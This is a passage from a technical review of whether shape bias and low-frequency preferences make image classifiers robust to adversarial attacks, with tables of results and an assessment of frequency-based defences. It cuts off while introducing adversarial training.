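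Two other networks in the table make a cleaner comparison because they had almost the same accuracy, both on unperturbed pictures and under attack. The one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had a shape bias of 0.52 and the highest low-frequency score of all 48 networks, while the one trained adversarially with a tiny L2 budget was close to the ordinary network on both measures. This weak adversarial training more than doubled accuracy under attack with little effect on either preference.

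Adversarial training produced all eleven of the most robust networks. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack rose with shape bias up to about 0.5 and then fell. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a balance of shape and texture might work best, but the small test budget, half a grey level, could also explain the peak. The network trained with a budget of 8/255 kept 96% of its normal accuracy under attack, compared with 92% for the 1/255 network, but its normal accuracy was 17.5 points lower. At this test budget, that loss outweighs the extra protection. A test at several grey levels would probably favour the networks trained with larger budgets and so move the peak to a higher shape bias.

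### Correlations that depend on the group

On a conference poster about the same work, Gavrikov and Keuper give rank correlations with accuracy under attack for all the networks and for two groups of them. The high-frequency score in the table works like the low-frequency one, but with the low frequencies removed. "None" means the correlation was not statistically significant.

| Property | All 48 networks | Adversarially trained | All others |
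|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 0.47 | None | None |
| Low-frequency score | 0.73 | None | 0.53 |
| High-frequency score | −0.40 | −0.59 | 0.53 |

Shape bias correlates with robustness across all the networks, but not within the adversarially trained group or within the rest. Adversarial training tends to raise both, which can produce a correlation across the whole collection even if the two are unrelated within each group. A rank correlation also misses a relationship that rises and then falls, as shape bias does among the adversarially trained networks.

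The low-frequency score correlates with robustness even among the networks that had no adversarial training, which is the best support in these data for the idea that a preference for low frequencies causes robustness. But the two most robust networks in that group had both trained on noisy images. Such training could make a network less sensitive to small changes in general and separately improve its score on filtered images.

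Among adversarially trained networks, those that could use high frequencies were less robust, but among other networks they were more robust. The high-frequency scores are tiny, usually 0.01 or 0.02 outside the adversarially trained group, so the correlation there may not mean much. Still, it shows that a network can become more robust without losing its ability to use fine detail.

### Are more human-like models harder to attack?

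If human preferences protect against attacks, models that resemble human vision in other ways might also be more robust. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) tested this in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* on 118 models of many designs. They took the models' scores on 106 tests from Brain-Score, a library that compares models with recordings from primate brains and with human behaviour. It also measures performance on tasks such as recognising low-contrast pictures. They then attacked each model using AutoAttack with perturbation limits of a quarter, a half and one grey level.

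Average similarity to biological vision predicted robustness poorly. A model's average score on the brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Its average score on human behaviour explained 7% at the smallest perturbation budget and had no significant relationship with robustness at the larger ones.

Some individual tests predicted robustness much better, including three scores based on cue-conflict images and two comparisons with the responses of early visual areas to textures. Hoak and colleagues confusingly describe the best predictors as measures of a preference for texture, even though the cue-conflict scores rise when a model chooses shape. The result is therefore consistent with the positive correlation between shape bias and robustness across Gavrikov and Keuper's networks.

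It has the same weakness, because the 118 models include several adversarially trained ones and Hoak and colleagues did not report separate correlations for the rest. They also left out seven models with a simulated early visual cortex because AutoAttack could not run on them properly. They suspected that earlier tests had overestimated these models' robustness.

Training a network to be robust can also change which frequencies it prefers. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that, compared with units in non-robust networks, units in robust networks prefer spatial frequencies closer to those preferred in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Adversarial training doesn't specify which frequencies a network should use, so any shift it causes results from training for robustness. The shift might still contribute to the robustness, but comparing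 trained networks can't show whether it does.

### The human frequency channel

Low frequencies may be the wrong ones for a network to prefer. To recognize objects, people rely mainly on one octave in the middle of the spectrum, from 28 to 56 cycles per image. Subramanian and colleagues call this band the human channel and suggest that networks with similarly narrow channels might be more robust.

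To measure a channel, they reduced pictures to 20% of their normal contrast and found how much noise in each of seven octaves brought accuracy down to 50%. They then fitted a bell curve to these thresholds and took the curve's width at half its height as the channel's width. People's channel was 1.0 octave wide. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 6.0, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

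Across all 76 networks, those with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias, and width alone explained 29% of the variation in shape bias. But adversarial training widened the channel, and the adversarially trained networks with the widest channels were the most robust. Adversarial training therefore makes networks more like people in robustness and shape bias, but less like people in the range of frequencies at which noise disrupts recognition.

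This counts against the idea that a narrow channel causes robustness but doesn't refute it, since adversarial training might work in spite of the wider channel. Among the other networks, those with narrower channels tended to be slightly more robust. But nearly all of those networks did badly under the attack, so they differed little in robustness.

### How the threshold affects the width

The fixed threshold of 50% can make a channel look wider than it is. Adversarially trained networks do poorly on low-contrast pictures, even without noise. Suppose one network is 90% accurate on the low-contrast pictures and another is 55% accurate, and noise in some octave removes a tenth of each network's correct answers. The first falls to 81% and the second to 49.5%. Only the second falls below the threshold, so it counts as more sensitive in that octave, although both lost the same fraction of their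 correct answers. If this happens in many octaves, the second network appears to have a wider channel.

A network that starts below 50% accuracy appears sensitive at every frequency, so the fitted curve becomes meaningless. Gavrikov and Keuper had this problem when they repeated the test with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Without a correction, the ordinary ResNet-50 and all the adversarially trained networks each had a fitted width of more than 11,000 octaves.

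They therefore divided each accuracy by the network's accuracy on low-contrast pictures without noise. In the example above, both networks would score 0.9. They also used all 50,000 validation pictures in every condition, whereas the original test used about 30.

The measurements in the appendix of their paper show wider channels in more robust networks, although the main text describes the corrected result as a reversal, with narrower channels in those networks. The ordinary network's channel was 5.7 octaves wide, while those of the networks trained with L-infinity budgets were 7.4 to 10.5. The poster also reports positive correlations between channel width and accuracy under attack, 0.49 for all networks and 0.65 for the adversarially trained ones, but no significant correlation for the others. So the corrected test also shows that adversarial training widens the channel, as Subramanian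 and colleagues found.

The relationship between channel width and shape bias did reverse. Subramanian and colleagues found that shape-biased networks had narrower channels, whereas Gavrikov and Keuper found that they had wider ones, with a correlation of 0.62. The choice of networks can explain the difference. Subramanian and colleagues included transformers and very large CNNs, some of which had a high shape bias and a fairly narrow channel. Gavrikov and Keuper tested only ResNet-50 networks, and many of the most shape-biased had been adversarially trained, which widens the channel.

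The exact widths are not very reliable. The test covers only seven octaves, so a fitted width of 7.4 or 10.5 octaves extends beyond the tested frequencies and means that the network was sensitive to almost all of them. When Gavrikov and Keuper applied their correction to the original 16-class version, the correlation between width and adversarial robustness across all networks disappeared. There is therefore little evidence that a narrow channel protects a network, and some evidence that the most robust networks don't have one.

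### Raising shape bias on purpose

In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) changed shape bias by changing the training pictures. They suspected that repainting improves robustness because it makes the pictures more varied, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. To separate the two effects, they needed pictures that encourage a classifier to use shape without adding much variety.

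An edge detector turned photographs from 20 ImageNet classes into black-and-white edge maps. A ResNet-18 trained first on the edge maps, then on a mixture of edge maps and photographs. Other networks trained on repainted photographs, on repainted edge maps, or on an equal blend of a photograph and its repainted edge map. All of them also trained on ordinary photographs and reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

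The table shows how often each network chose the shape or the texture class in 100 cue-conflict images, the resulting shape bias, and its average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Training pictures | Shape choices | Texture choices | Shape bias | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0% |
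| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8% |
| Photographs blended with repainted edge maps | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps raised shape bias from 0.22 to 0.75 but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. Training on the blended images gave the highest accuracy on corrupted images but the smallest increase in shape bias. Repainting improved accuracy whether the network was trained on photographs or edge maps, which supports the explanation based on variety.

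Mummadi and colleagues also claim that edge maps produce a stronger shape bias than repainted photographs do, but this depends on the measure. The network trained on edge maps chose the shape more often than the one trained on repainted photographs (46 times compared with 34), but it also chose the texture more often, and its ratio of shape to texture choices was lower. Their main conclusion still holds, because on both measures the edge-map network relied much more on shape than the ordinary network did, and it was no more robust.

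Another of their experiments suggests that ordinary networks already have useful shape features but give them little weight. They froze all the filters in an ordinary network and retrained only the numbers that scale and shift the activations between layers. Retraining on blurred pictures raised the network's accuracy on such pictures from 43% to 77%. Retraining on repainted pictures instead raised its shape choices on 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 130. A large change in shape bias therefore doesn't require the network to learn new filters. If the filters that measure shape keep their high gain at fine detail, an attacker can still exploit that gain.

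Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*. They trained a ResNet-50 with each of 39 kinds of distortion and tested each network on 17 sets of altered pictures. Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style, but worse on noise and blur.

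Neither study attacked its networks, so the results don't directly show whether shape bias protects against PGD. They do undermine the claim that it protects against corruptions, which is where the broader claim about robustness began. The best evidence on PGD comes from Gavrikov and Keuper, who found that the network trained only on repainted pictures failed under attack more often than any other.

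### Networks trained to resemble the brain

Networks become more robust when they are also trained to match activity recorded from an animal's or a person's visual cortex. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (*Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, 2023) proposed that this is partly because the networks inherit the brain's preference for low frequencies. They also found that a fixed blur at a network's input could improve robustness. Shao and colleagues point out that a blur layer changes the gradients an attacker uses, so it is hard to know whether the improvement comes from the network's preference or the altered gradients.

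Shao and colleagues studied networks trained to classify pictures and, at the same time, to match brain scans of people looking at photographs. Each network's last hidden layer learned to match the activity of one of seven visual regions. The later the region in the brain's processing sequence, the more robust the network became. Networks trained to match random signals, or brain activity recorded for different pictures, did not show these gains.

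The perturbations that fooled the brain-matched networks suggest that these networks also used different frequencies. Robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the share of a perturbation's power in the human channel, but this correlation alone doesn't show that using this band makes networks robust.

Even before any intervention, there are reasons to be cautious about treating the correlation as causal. It is based on ten networks, and seven of them follow the order of the brain regions, so anything else that increases along that order would also correlate strongly with robustness. The power shares of the bands must also add up to 100%, so if the share above 56 cycles falls, the share in some other band has to rise.

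### Scrambling the phase

Shao and colleagues then used phase scrambling to train new networks to rely on particular frequencies. Each wave in a picture has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which fixes the position of its stripes. Where a pale cat meets a dark sofa, the phases of waves of many frequencies line up, so the waves change from bright to dark at the same place and together form a sharp edge. Phase scrambling shifts each wave by a random amount, so the same waves at the same strengths make a cloudy pattern with no recognisable outline.

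To scramble only some frequencies, the researchers used a mask *M* with a value between 0 and 1 at each frequency. They drew a random phase φᵣ for each wave and computed the new phase as

φ′ = angle of [*M* · e^(iφ) + (1 − *M*) · e^(iφᵣ)].

With *M* = 1 the wave stays in place, and with *M* = 0 its position is random. Values in between move it part of the way to the random position. If the original phase is 0°, the random phase is 90° and *M* is 0.5, the new phase is 45°. The amplitude is the same for every *M*.

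Blurring the training pictures removes most of their fine detail, but it doesn't discourage a network from using fine detail when it appears. Scrambling the fine waves does, because they remain at full strength in positions unrelated to the label. A network that relies on their arrangement makes mistakes, and training corrects it. Scrambling also keeps the amplitudes, so a change in the contrast of the training pictures can't explain the results.

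The method leaves some information in the scrambled bands. For example, a zebra's stripes may still produce unusually strong waves at one frequency and in one direction, and a network could learn to use that strength without information about where the stripes are.

The team trained ResNet-18s from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes, with five networks for every setting. They replaced 30% of the training pictures with scrambled versions to create a weak bias, or 50% to create a strong one. They then attacked each network with PGD at L-infinity budgets from 1 to 7 grey levels and combined the accuracies into a single measure of robustness.

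Three of the masks preserved low frequencies. The first left only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image intact. The second copied a blur 1.5 pixels wide, the setting that had worked best for Li and colleagues. That blur keeps half the strength of a 28-cycle wave but only 6% of a 56-cycle wave, so this mask also preserves part of the human channel. The third used blurs of several widths. If robustness depended on the human channel, the second and third masks should have worked better than the first, and a mask that preserved only the human channel should have worked best.

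| Frequencies left intact | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel only | Clearly lower |
| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low, following a single blur | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low, following several blurs | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some pictures, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
| All except the human channel | Lower |
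| All except below 3.5 cycles | Lower still |

Training the networks towards the human channel made them less robust, and the stronger version of this training reduced their robustness more than the weaker version did. Adding a preference for very low frequencies did not restore the lost robustness.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

The human-channel result means little unless the training changed which frequencies the networks used, so Shao and colleagues checked this by computing the spectrum of new perturbations for each network. The spectra had shifted towards the intended band, so the networks did rely more on the human channel, yet they were still easier to fool.

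The human channel might instead be necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The last two rows of the table show what happens when one band is scrambled and the rest are left alone. Scrambling the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling the lowest frequencies reduced it more. The human channel therefore has no special importance for these networks.

The team also repeated the main experiment with filtered images instead of scrambled ones. Filtering changed the networks' use of frequencies less precisely and did not make them more robust, even when it favoured low frequencies.

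Shao and colleagues also tested whether the small benefit of a low-frequency preference could explain the brain-matched networks' robustness. The brain-matched networks had started from weights already trained on ImageNet, unlike the earlier low-frequency networks, so the team trained another set of low-frequency networks from similar weights. One group shifted towards low frequencies about twice as far as the brain-matched networks had, but was no more robust than any of them. Another shifted up to four times as far, but was only as robust as a brain-matched network that had hardly shifted at all. If the low-frequency preference were the main cause of robustness, the larger shifts should have produced larger gains.

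Finally, they compared how the networks and the brain represent similarities between pictures. They measured how differently each network responded to the two photographs in every pair from a set of 1,000, then did the same for three brain regions. Training on brain activity brought the networks' representations closer to the brain's, whereas training towards particular frequencies brought most networks little or no closer. The brain-matched networks had evidently learned more than which frequencies to rely on.

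*Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge in Neurally Aligned…* (2026), a conference abstract by the same team, states that none of the frequency preferences improved robustness. The full paper makes a more cautious claim, which allows for a modest gain from low frequencies. According to both, a preference for certain frequencies can't explain most of the brain-matched networks' robustness.

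Training towards the human channel did harm, possibly because natural photographs have less contrast in that channel than at low frequencies. A network that depends on the channel therefore depends on evidence that a fairly small perturbation can fake. People use the same channel and are not fooled, so their protection must come from how they use it.

### What the interventions leave open

In these experiments, neither a high score on the cue-conflict test nor reliance on the human channel makes a network robust. The network with the highest shape bias among Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 was also the easiest to fool. A preference for low frequencies may help a little, but networks that acquire a strong one can remain almost as vulnerable as before.

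A preference for shape might still help if networks relied on overall form rather than short, sharp contours. Repainted pictures and edge maps both encourage a network to use such contours, which a small perturbation can disturb. Networks trained on the developmental visual diet made more use of overall form and resisted very small attacks better, but the diet changed blur, contrast and colour together. The frequency experiments are also limited, because Shao and colleagues used one small CNN design and changed only its training pictures, while the human visual system may get its frequency preferences from fixed wiring that training pictures can't imitate.

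In these studies, no one has tried to remove the preference while keeping the robustness. Researchers could train three sets of networks to similar accuracy on ordinary pictures. The first would be trained adversarially in the usual way. The second would also be trained adversarially, but with a penalty that holds shape bias and reliance on each frequency band at the levels of an ordinary network. The third would have the first set's preferences but no adversarial training. Researchers would then use an adaptive attack to search for the smallest perturbation that fools each network.

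If the preferences cause the robustness, the penalty should remove most of the benefit of adversarial training, and the third set should gain much of it. If they are side effects, the penalised networks should stay robust and the third set should remain easy to fool. The weakly trained network in Gavrikov and Keuper's collection became much more robust while its preferences hardly changed, which suggests they are side effects. But its robustness was tested only against perturbations of half a grey level, and resisting larger ones might require changing what the network relies on.

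## Defences that remove or suppress high frequencies

Shao and colleagues changed which frequencies networks prefer by altering their training images, but this hardly improved robustness. A defence can go further and block high frequencies, either in the input image or inside the network. If high frequencies are the main cause of the vulnerability, a network that barely responds to them should resist attack even when the attacker knows about the defence. If the vulnerability isn't specific to high frequencies, the defence should work only until the attacker adapts.

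### Cleaning the picture first

The simplest defence cleans each picture before the network classifies it. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested several ways of doing this on ImageNet.

One defence was JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, splits each block into cosine waves and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step, which is generally larger for finer waves. In the usual tables for this quality, the step is 8 for the coarsest component of brightness and about 50 for the finest, so most faint, fine waves are rounded to zero.

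Another method, total-variation minimisation, keeps a random half of the pixels and looks for the smoothest picture that roughly agrees with them. With *x* for the attacked picture, *z* for the cleaned one and *M* for a mask that is 1 at the kept pixels and 0 elsewhere, it minimises

‖*M* · (*z* − *x*)‖ + λ · TV(*z*).

Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a single row, an edge of 40 grey levels has a TV of 40, and so does a pattern that alternates between plus and minus 2 over eleven pixels. Flattening the pattern changes each pixel by only 2, whereas flattening the edge would change many pixels by about 20. The method therefore removes faint grain but keeps strong edges, which a plain blur would soften.

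Image quilting rebuilds the whole attacked picture from 5-by-5-pixel patches of clean photographs. It searches a collection of a million such patches for ones that closely resemble the picture.

Guo and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on pictures cleaned by each method, then attacked the retrained networks without accounting for the cleaning step. The perturbations had an L2 length of about 6% of the picture's. Under a repeated version of FGSM, accuracy was 41.0% with total-variation minimisation and 33.2% with quilting, while the same kind of attack fooled an undefended network on nearly every picture. On unperturbed pictures, accuracy was 66.3% with total-variation minimisation and 69.7% with quilting, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. JPEG compression was a weak defence even in this test.

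### What a fixed filter leaves to the attacker

A small invented example shows why such results can mislead. Suppose a network's score for "cat" depends on four waves, from coarse to fine, and that one unit of each wave changes the score by 1, 2, 3 and 4. "Cat" leads by 2, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 1. The best perturbation divides the budget in proportion to the four gains and lowers the score by

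√(1² + 2² + 3² + 4²) = 5.5,

which is more than enough. Now add a filter that removes the two finest waves, and suppose that "cat" still leads by 2. Only the coarse part of the old perturbation passes through, and it lowers the score by 0.9. The defence seems to work.

An attacker who knows about the filter puts the whole budget into the two waves that pass. This lowers the score by √(1² + 2²) = 2.2, so the network fails again. The filter has made the attack about 2.4 times harder, whereas the first test suggested a factor of 6. Retraining can reduce this benefit, because a network that no longer receives fine detail may give more weight to the remaining waves. If their two gains doubled, the attacker could lower the score by 4.5.

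Real networks show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues' low-pass filters recovered some accuracy against an attacker who had not prepared for them, but Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency attacks defeated several defences. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reported that perturbations steered towards lower frequencies survived JPEG compression and smoothing better than those of an earlier attack.

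### Gains that came from unusable gradients

Guo and colleagues expected median filtering to be a weak defence because an attacker can compute a gradient through a simple filter. They thought total-variation minimisation and quilting were stronger because both involve random choices and are hard to differentiate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed that these properties had kept the attack from finding adversarial examples but had not eliminated them.

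Suppose a compression program rounds a wave's strength to the nearest multiple of 10. Strengths of 13 and 13.5 both become 10, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a strength of 16 becomes 20, so a larger change does affect the network.

The attack gets around this by using the real cleaning step when it computes the network's answer and ignoring that step when it computes the gradient. With *g* for the cleaning step and *f* for the network, it uses the approximation

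gradient of *f*(*g*(*x*)) at *x* ≈ gradient of *f* at *g*(*x*).

The attack can compute gradients as if cleaning left the picture unchanged, because a cleaned picture closely resembles the original. Each attack step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. If the cleaning is random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws so that the perturbation works for most of them.

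The strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences had kept more than 60% accuracy against perturbations with an L2 norm 1% of the image's. The new attack reduced this to 0% with perturbations of the same size, and every targeted attack succeeded. The same study examined nine defences from one 2018 conference. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

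The 0% result shows that the cleaning methods don't make a network robust, but it doesn't show that coarse perturbations alone would have been enough to defeat them. The attack could use any frequency that survived the cleaning, and JPEG and total-variation minimisation both let strong fine detail through.

### A front end modelled on the visual cortex

A defence built into the network is easier to test because the attacker can usually compute a useful gradient. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced the first layers of ordinary CNNs with a fixed model of the visual area V1 and called the resulting networks VOneNets.

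The model has 512 filters, each a small patch of stripes that fades towards its edges. Recordings from monkeys determine the filters' mix of sizes, directions and spatial frequencies, and the filters stay fixed during training. The outputs of half the filters pass through ReLU, like simple cells in V1. The other half imitate complex cells, which respond to stripes wherever the bright and dark bands fall within the patch. The model adds random noise to every response, with a variance equal to the strength of the response, because real neurons vary in this way. The rest of the network trains normally on the noisy output.

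For a ResNet-50, the new front end raised average accuracy under PGD from 16.4% to 51.1% but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 75.6% to 71.7%. The attack used gradients through the whole network, averaging ten at each step to reduce the effect of the noise. However, the L-infinity limits were small, at a quarter of a grey level and one grey level, and accuracy fell to zero at larger limits.

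Dapello and colleagues then removed one component at a time and retrained the network. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Removed component | Under PGD | Unperturbed |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency filters | −3.8 | −4.7 |
| Low-frequency filters | −1.6 | +0.1 |
| Complex cells | −4.5 | +0.8 |
| Simple cells | −2.0 | −2.1 |
| Noise | −30.6 | +2.6 |

Removing the high-frequency filters lowered the network's accuracy under attack, though it should have made the network more robust if high frequencies were the main weakness. Much of that loss probably reflects lower accuracy on unperturbed pictures, since the network kept about 71% of its normal accuracy under attack with or without them. The filters classed as high-frequency also covered middle frequencies, because the dividing line was 2 cycles per degree in pictures 8 degrees wide, or 16 cycles per image.

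Most of the benefit depended on the noise. Without it, the front end raised accuracy under attack by only about 4 points over an ordinary ResNet-50. Noise can protect a network by making the gradient unreliable, but Dapello and colleagues found that more than half of the gain remained when they switched the noise off after training, apparently because training with it had made the later layers less sensitive. Adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the full improvement across attacks and common corruptions, so the filters and the noise work better together than separately.

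The exact size of the gain is still uncertain, because Hoak and colleagues could not test such networks properly with AutoAttack.

### Sampling without aliasing

Other changes to the network target aliasing, which can turn a fine perturbation into a coarse one. Blurring a feature map before shrinking it reduces aliasing, but a small blur filter can't remove it completely. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) introduced a layer that removes all of it. The layer computes the Fourier transform of each feature map, keeps only the lower half of the frequencies in each direction, and transforms the result back into a map of half the width and height.

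Removing aliasing alone hardly helped. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 7.2% to 10.0% under PGD with a budget of one grey level, and lowered its accuracy on unperturbed images by 0.4 points. Grabinski and colleagues had expected that removing aliasing would not be enough to make a network robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba reported a much larger gain at two grey levels from reducing aliasing in a ResNet-50, so the benefit seems to depend on the network and the method.

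The layer was much more useful with FGSM adversarial training. This training is fast but prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network stays resistant to FGSM but loses its resistance to stronger attacks. At a budget of 8/255, the ordinary network trained on FGSM examples had 0.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network with frequency-cut pooling had 36.7%, while three other pooling methods designed to reduce aliasing reached at most 5.9%. On unperturbed pictures, the frequency cut lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 84.8%.

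Cutting a spectrum off sharply also creates faint ripples around edges. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023) reduced these ripples by fading out the higher frequencies before the cut. Without adversarial training, this raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under an automatic version of PGD from 72.5% to 75.1%, with no loss of accuracy on unperturbed pictures, but it made another ResNet design slightly less robust. The attack must have been very weak, because the unmodified ResNet-18 still classified nearly three quarters of the pictures correctly.

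### Penalising fine-grained filters

Instead of cutting frequencies at the sampling steps, Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*, discouraged the network from learning fine-grained filters. They wrote each 3 by 3 filter as a weighted sum of nine fixed patterns, from a flat average to a fine checkerboard. Training then minimised

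*L* + λ · *R*,

where *L* is the usual loss and *R* grows with the weights on the finest patterns. *R* also grows if the flat pattern has a smaller weight than the next coarsest ones. In the main version, the penalty applies only to the first third of the layers, where adversarial training also shifts filters towards low frequencies.

The table compares this penalty with several pooling methods in a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity budget of one grey level. None of the networks was adversarially trained, and each figure is an average of five runs.

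| Network | Unperturbed | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | 30.9% | 10.8% |
| Frequency-cut pooling | 91.5% | 30.3% | 8.5% |
| Wavelet pooling | 89.9% | 27.9% | 13.8% |
| Fixed blur before sampling | 89.9% | 29.4% | 15.6% |
| Learned blur before sampling | 89.5% | 32.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter penalty | 90.5% | 44.4% | 29.1% |

The filter penalty nearly tripled accuracy under AutoAttack and lowered accuracy on unperturbed pictures by less than one point. The penalty leaves the gradient usable, so the improvement is good evidence that sensitivity to fine patterns contributes to the vulnerability on CIFAR-10. But the penalised network still failed on most pictures when the perturbation was limited to one grey level.

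The gain was smaller in other tests. A larger CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-9, improved from 37.5% to 44.8%, but the same design improved only from 9.6% to 10.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. The small gain on Tiny-ImageNet fits Maiya and colleagues' finding that perturbations for that dataset rely less on high frequencies.

On ImageNet, the penalty raised one CNN's accuracy under PGD at one grey level from 2.3% to at most 5.3%. It made ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer CNN, more shape-based, raising its score on cue-conflict images from 24.8% to 32.3%, but the network's accuracy under PGD rose only from 3.9% to 4.2%. Lukasik and colleagues left out AutoAttack because networks without adversarial training had about 0% accuracy under it.

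### Training on blurred pictures

A third kind of defence changes the network's training rather than its design. The simplest version is to blur or filter the training pictures. Shao and colleagues found that this did not make their networks more robust, even when the filter removed nearly everything above 3.5 cycles per image. The test was fair because the networks classified the attacked pictures without the filters, so nothing interfered with the gradient. They suggest that filtering may be too weak a way to change what a network relies on, since networks use whatever predictive cues remain.

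*Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) describes a different use of blur, in which training penalises differences between a CNN's early-layer activations for an image and for a low-pass version of it. The method assumes that texture is mostly high-frequency and shape mostly low-frequency. It is meant to improve robustness to common corruptions, not attacks. Bernhard and colleagues applied a similar penalty to class scores, but it gave no protection against PGD on CIFAR-10.

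### Penalising the gradient's spectrum

Another approach is to change the gradient that PGD follows. In *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, Chan, Ong and Tan (2022) computed this gradient's Fourier transform during training and rewarded networks whose gradients had more of their strength at low frequencies.

For a single row of pixels, let *M*₁ to *M*ₙ be the gradient's strength at each frequency, from lowest to highest. The measure of low-frequency bias is

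*B* = *M*₁^α₁ × *M*₂^α₂ × … × *M*ₙ^αₙ,

where the exponents fall evenly from 1 to −1. With four frequencies they are 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1. Strengths of 8, 4, 2 and 1 give *B* = 10.1, and the same strengths in reverse order give 0.1. Training adds −λ log *B* to the usual loss, so a larger *B* lowers the total.

Doubling all four strengths leaves *B* unchanged, so the penalty changes the gradient's balance between coarse and fine patterns without necessarily reducing its size. The penalty is therefore a useful test of the frequency explanation. If the balance matters most, the penalty should help even when the network's overall sensitivity stays the same.

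The penalty did not help on its own. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 0% with or without it, and accuracy on unperturbed images stayed at 93.1%. Results on house-number images, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet were similar, with no network above 0.2% under PGD. Chan and colleagues concluded that strong adversarial examples are more than high-frequency noise.

As with frequency-cut pooling, the benefit appeared only when combined with FGSM training. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks trained at a budget of 8/255. GradAlign is a penalty that also prevents catastrophic overfitting, but it smooths the loss around each picture instead of targeting any frequency.

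| Adversarial training | Unperturbed | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.8% | 0% |
| FGSM with frequency penalty | 79.9% | 43.2% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 80.1% | 43.7% |
| PGD | 79.3% | 46.6% |

The frequency penalty made a large difference here, but GradAlign did as well without using frequency. Both seem to work by keeping FGSM training from failing, plausibly because one large step finds good adversarial examples only if the gradient stays similar along the way, and both penalties may help keep it similar. PGD training was slightly more robust than either, without a frequency penalty.

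The preference for low frequencies also had a drawback. Adding the penalty to FGSM training raised accuracy on pictures with Gaussian noise from 69.4% to 76.6%, but lowered it on foggy pictures from 63.0% to 56.6%. Fog mostly changes an image's low frequencies, so it more easily disturbs a network that depends on them.

### How to check a claimed defence

The attack should go through the filter. If the defence rounds values, selects patches or makes random choices, the attacker needs a usable substitute for the gradient or an average over many draws. AutoAttack alone is not enough in these cases. It consists of two automatic versions of PGD, an attack called FAB and Square Attack (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). Only Square Attack works without a gradient, so a rounding step can disable the other three.

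Any of three results suggests that the gradient is misleading the attack: FGSM does at least as well as PGD, an attacker without the network's weights does at least as well as one with them, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses. A defence that produces none of these results may still not work. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that researchers wrongly treat a checklist of such tests as conclusive, particularly for defences that add noise.

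Defences that filter out high frequencies should also be tested against low-frequency attacks. The attacker should be able to use the whole perturbation budget in the frequencies that the filter lets through, and the evaluation should report the smallest successful perturbation in each frequency band. If a defence makes fine perturbations ten times harder to find but coarse ones no harder, attackers can switch to coarse ones, and the network gains little protection.

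The attacker's budget should increase until accuracy reaches zero. An attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so if accuracy still levels off above zero, the attack has failed. The full curve of accuracy against budget also shows whether a gain at one grey level persists at four or eight.

Robust accuracy should always be reported with accuracy on unperturbed images, ideally alongside results for an adversarially trained network of similar accuracy. When Guo and colleagues added quilting to a network that had not trained on quilted images, its accuracy on unperturbed images dropped severely, then hardly fell further as the attack grew stronger.

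## Defences that train or denoise against any small perturbation

A defence that blocks fine patterns leaves the attacker free to use coarser ones. Three other defences don't choose a frequency band in advance. Adversarial training trains a network to classify pictures correctly under the worst perturbations an attack can find. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common label. Diffusion purification adds noise to the picture, then removes it with a generative model. All three still affect high frequencies most, because fine detail in photographs has so little contrast that a perturbation or added noise easily overwhelms it.

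### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a small average loss on the training pictures. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each picture with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation could cause:

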